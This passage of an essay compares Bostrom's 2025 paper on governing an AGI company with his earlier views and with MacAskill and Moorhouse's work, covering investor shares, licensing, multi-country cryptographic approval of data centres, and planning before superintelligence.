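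Poor people could buy few shares or none. The girl in Azerbaijan would depend on taxes, charities or a government that invested for her. Bostrom admits the inequality but asks what realistic alternative would give her more. He also repeats the argument for epsilon-magnanimity on a larger scale. If one slightly generous investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, every person alive could have ten solar systems.

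### How far Bostrom's views have moved

Bostrom had long favoured a good singleton over a world of competing powers, but in his 2025 paper he takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. He still worries that close rivals would leave the leading developer too little time for safety work. If people want to avoid competition, he suggests, the government could license a single company, block its rivals or merge them into it.

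His view of extreme profits has changed more. He once proposed a trillion-dollar ceiling on what shareholders could keep, but he now wants governments to promise investors not to impose confiscatory taxes. A company could still sign a windfall clause voluntarily, but investors attracted by the prospect of enormous profits would probably resist one.

The new paper also includes a check on concentrated power that conditional stabilization lacked. Several countries could hold cryptographic keys to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. If nine countries held keys and the computers required four approvals, at least six would have to withhold approval to shut them down. Bostrom intends this mainly to protect investors from the American government. The same system could also stop a company or government from using AGI against the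 rest of the world, if they couldn't move their AI to other computers.

He still expects events to move too fast for ordinary lawmaking. The 2018 answer was a government that could change constitutions quickly. In 2025 he compares AGI to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgment. He recommends close contact between the company and senior officials, and acknowledges that the outcome would then depend heavily on the character of a few people.

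### Old arguments in new papers

Bostrom builds on earlier work, citing Dafoe's agenda, the 2013 race model, his own openness paper and the propositions he wrote with Shulman. He doesn't cite the 2018 policy paper, but he uses its unusual term "resource-satiable" for goals that a limited amount of wealth can fully satisfy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse come closer to starting from scratch. They cite neither the policy paper nor Shulman and Bostrom's work on digital minds, though they reach several of the same conclusions. They do cite other work by people from FHI and GovAI, including Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations on settling other galaxies and a paper by Dafoe and Garfinkel on attack and defence. They could have absorbed the older arguments through conversation, since Bostrom thanks them both for comments on his 2025 paper. When they announced *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,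 they said it would set the high-level agenda for Forethought's work, much as Dafoe's agenda had done at GovAI. Digital minds and space therefore now have a place in a research programme, which they lacked in 2018.

The two 2025 papers differ on how much to settle before full superintelligence. Bostrom limits his plan to the period before it arrives, because he finds it very hard to imagine good government for a world that humans share with many kinds of digital minds. He hopes leaders will see more clearly by then and have superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about promises gives a reason not to wait that long. Even if the advisers know exactly how to divide power fairly, whoever has most of it by then will have to agree to the division.
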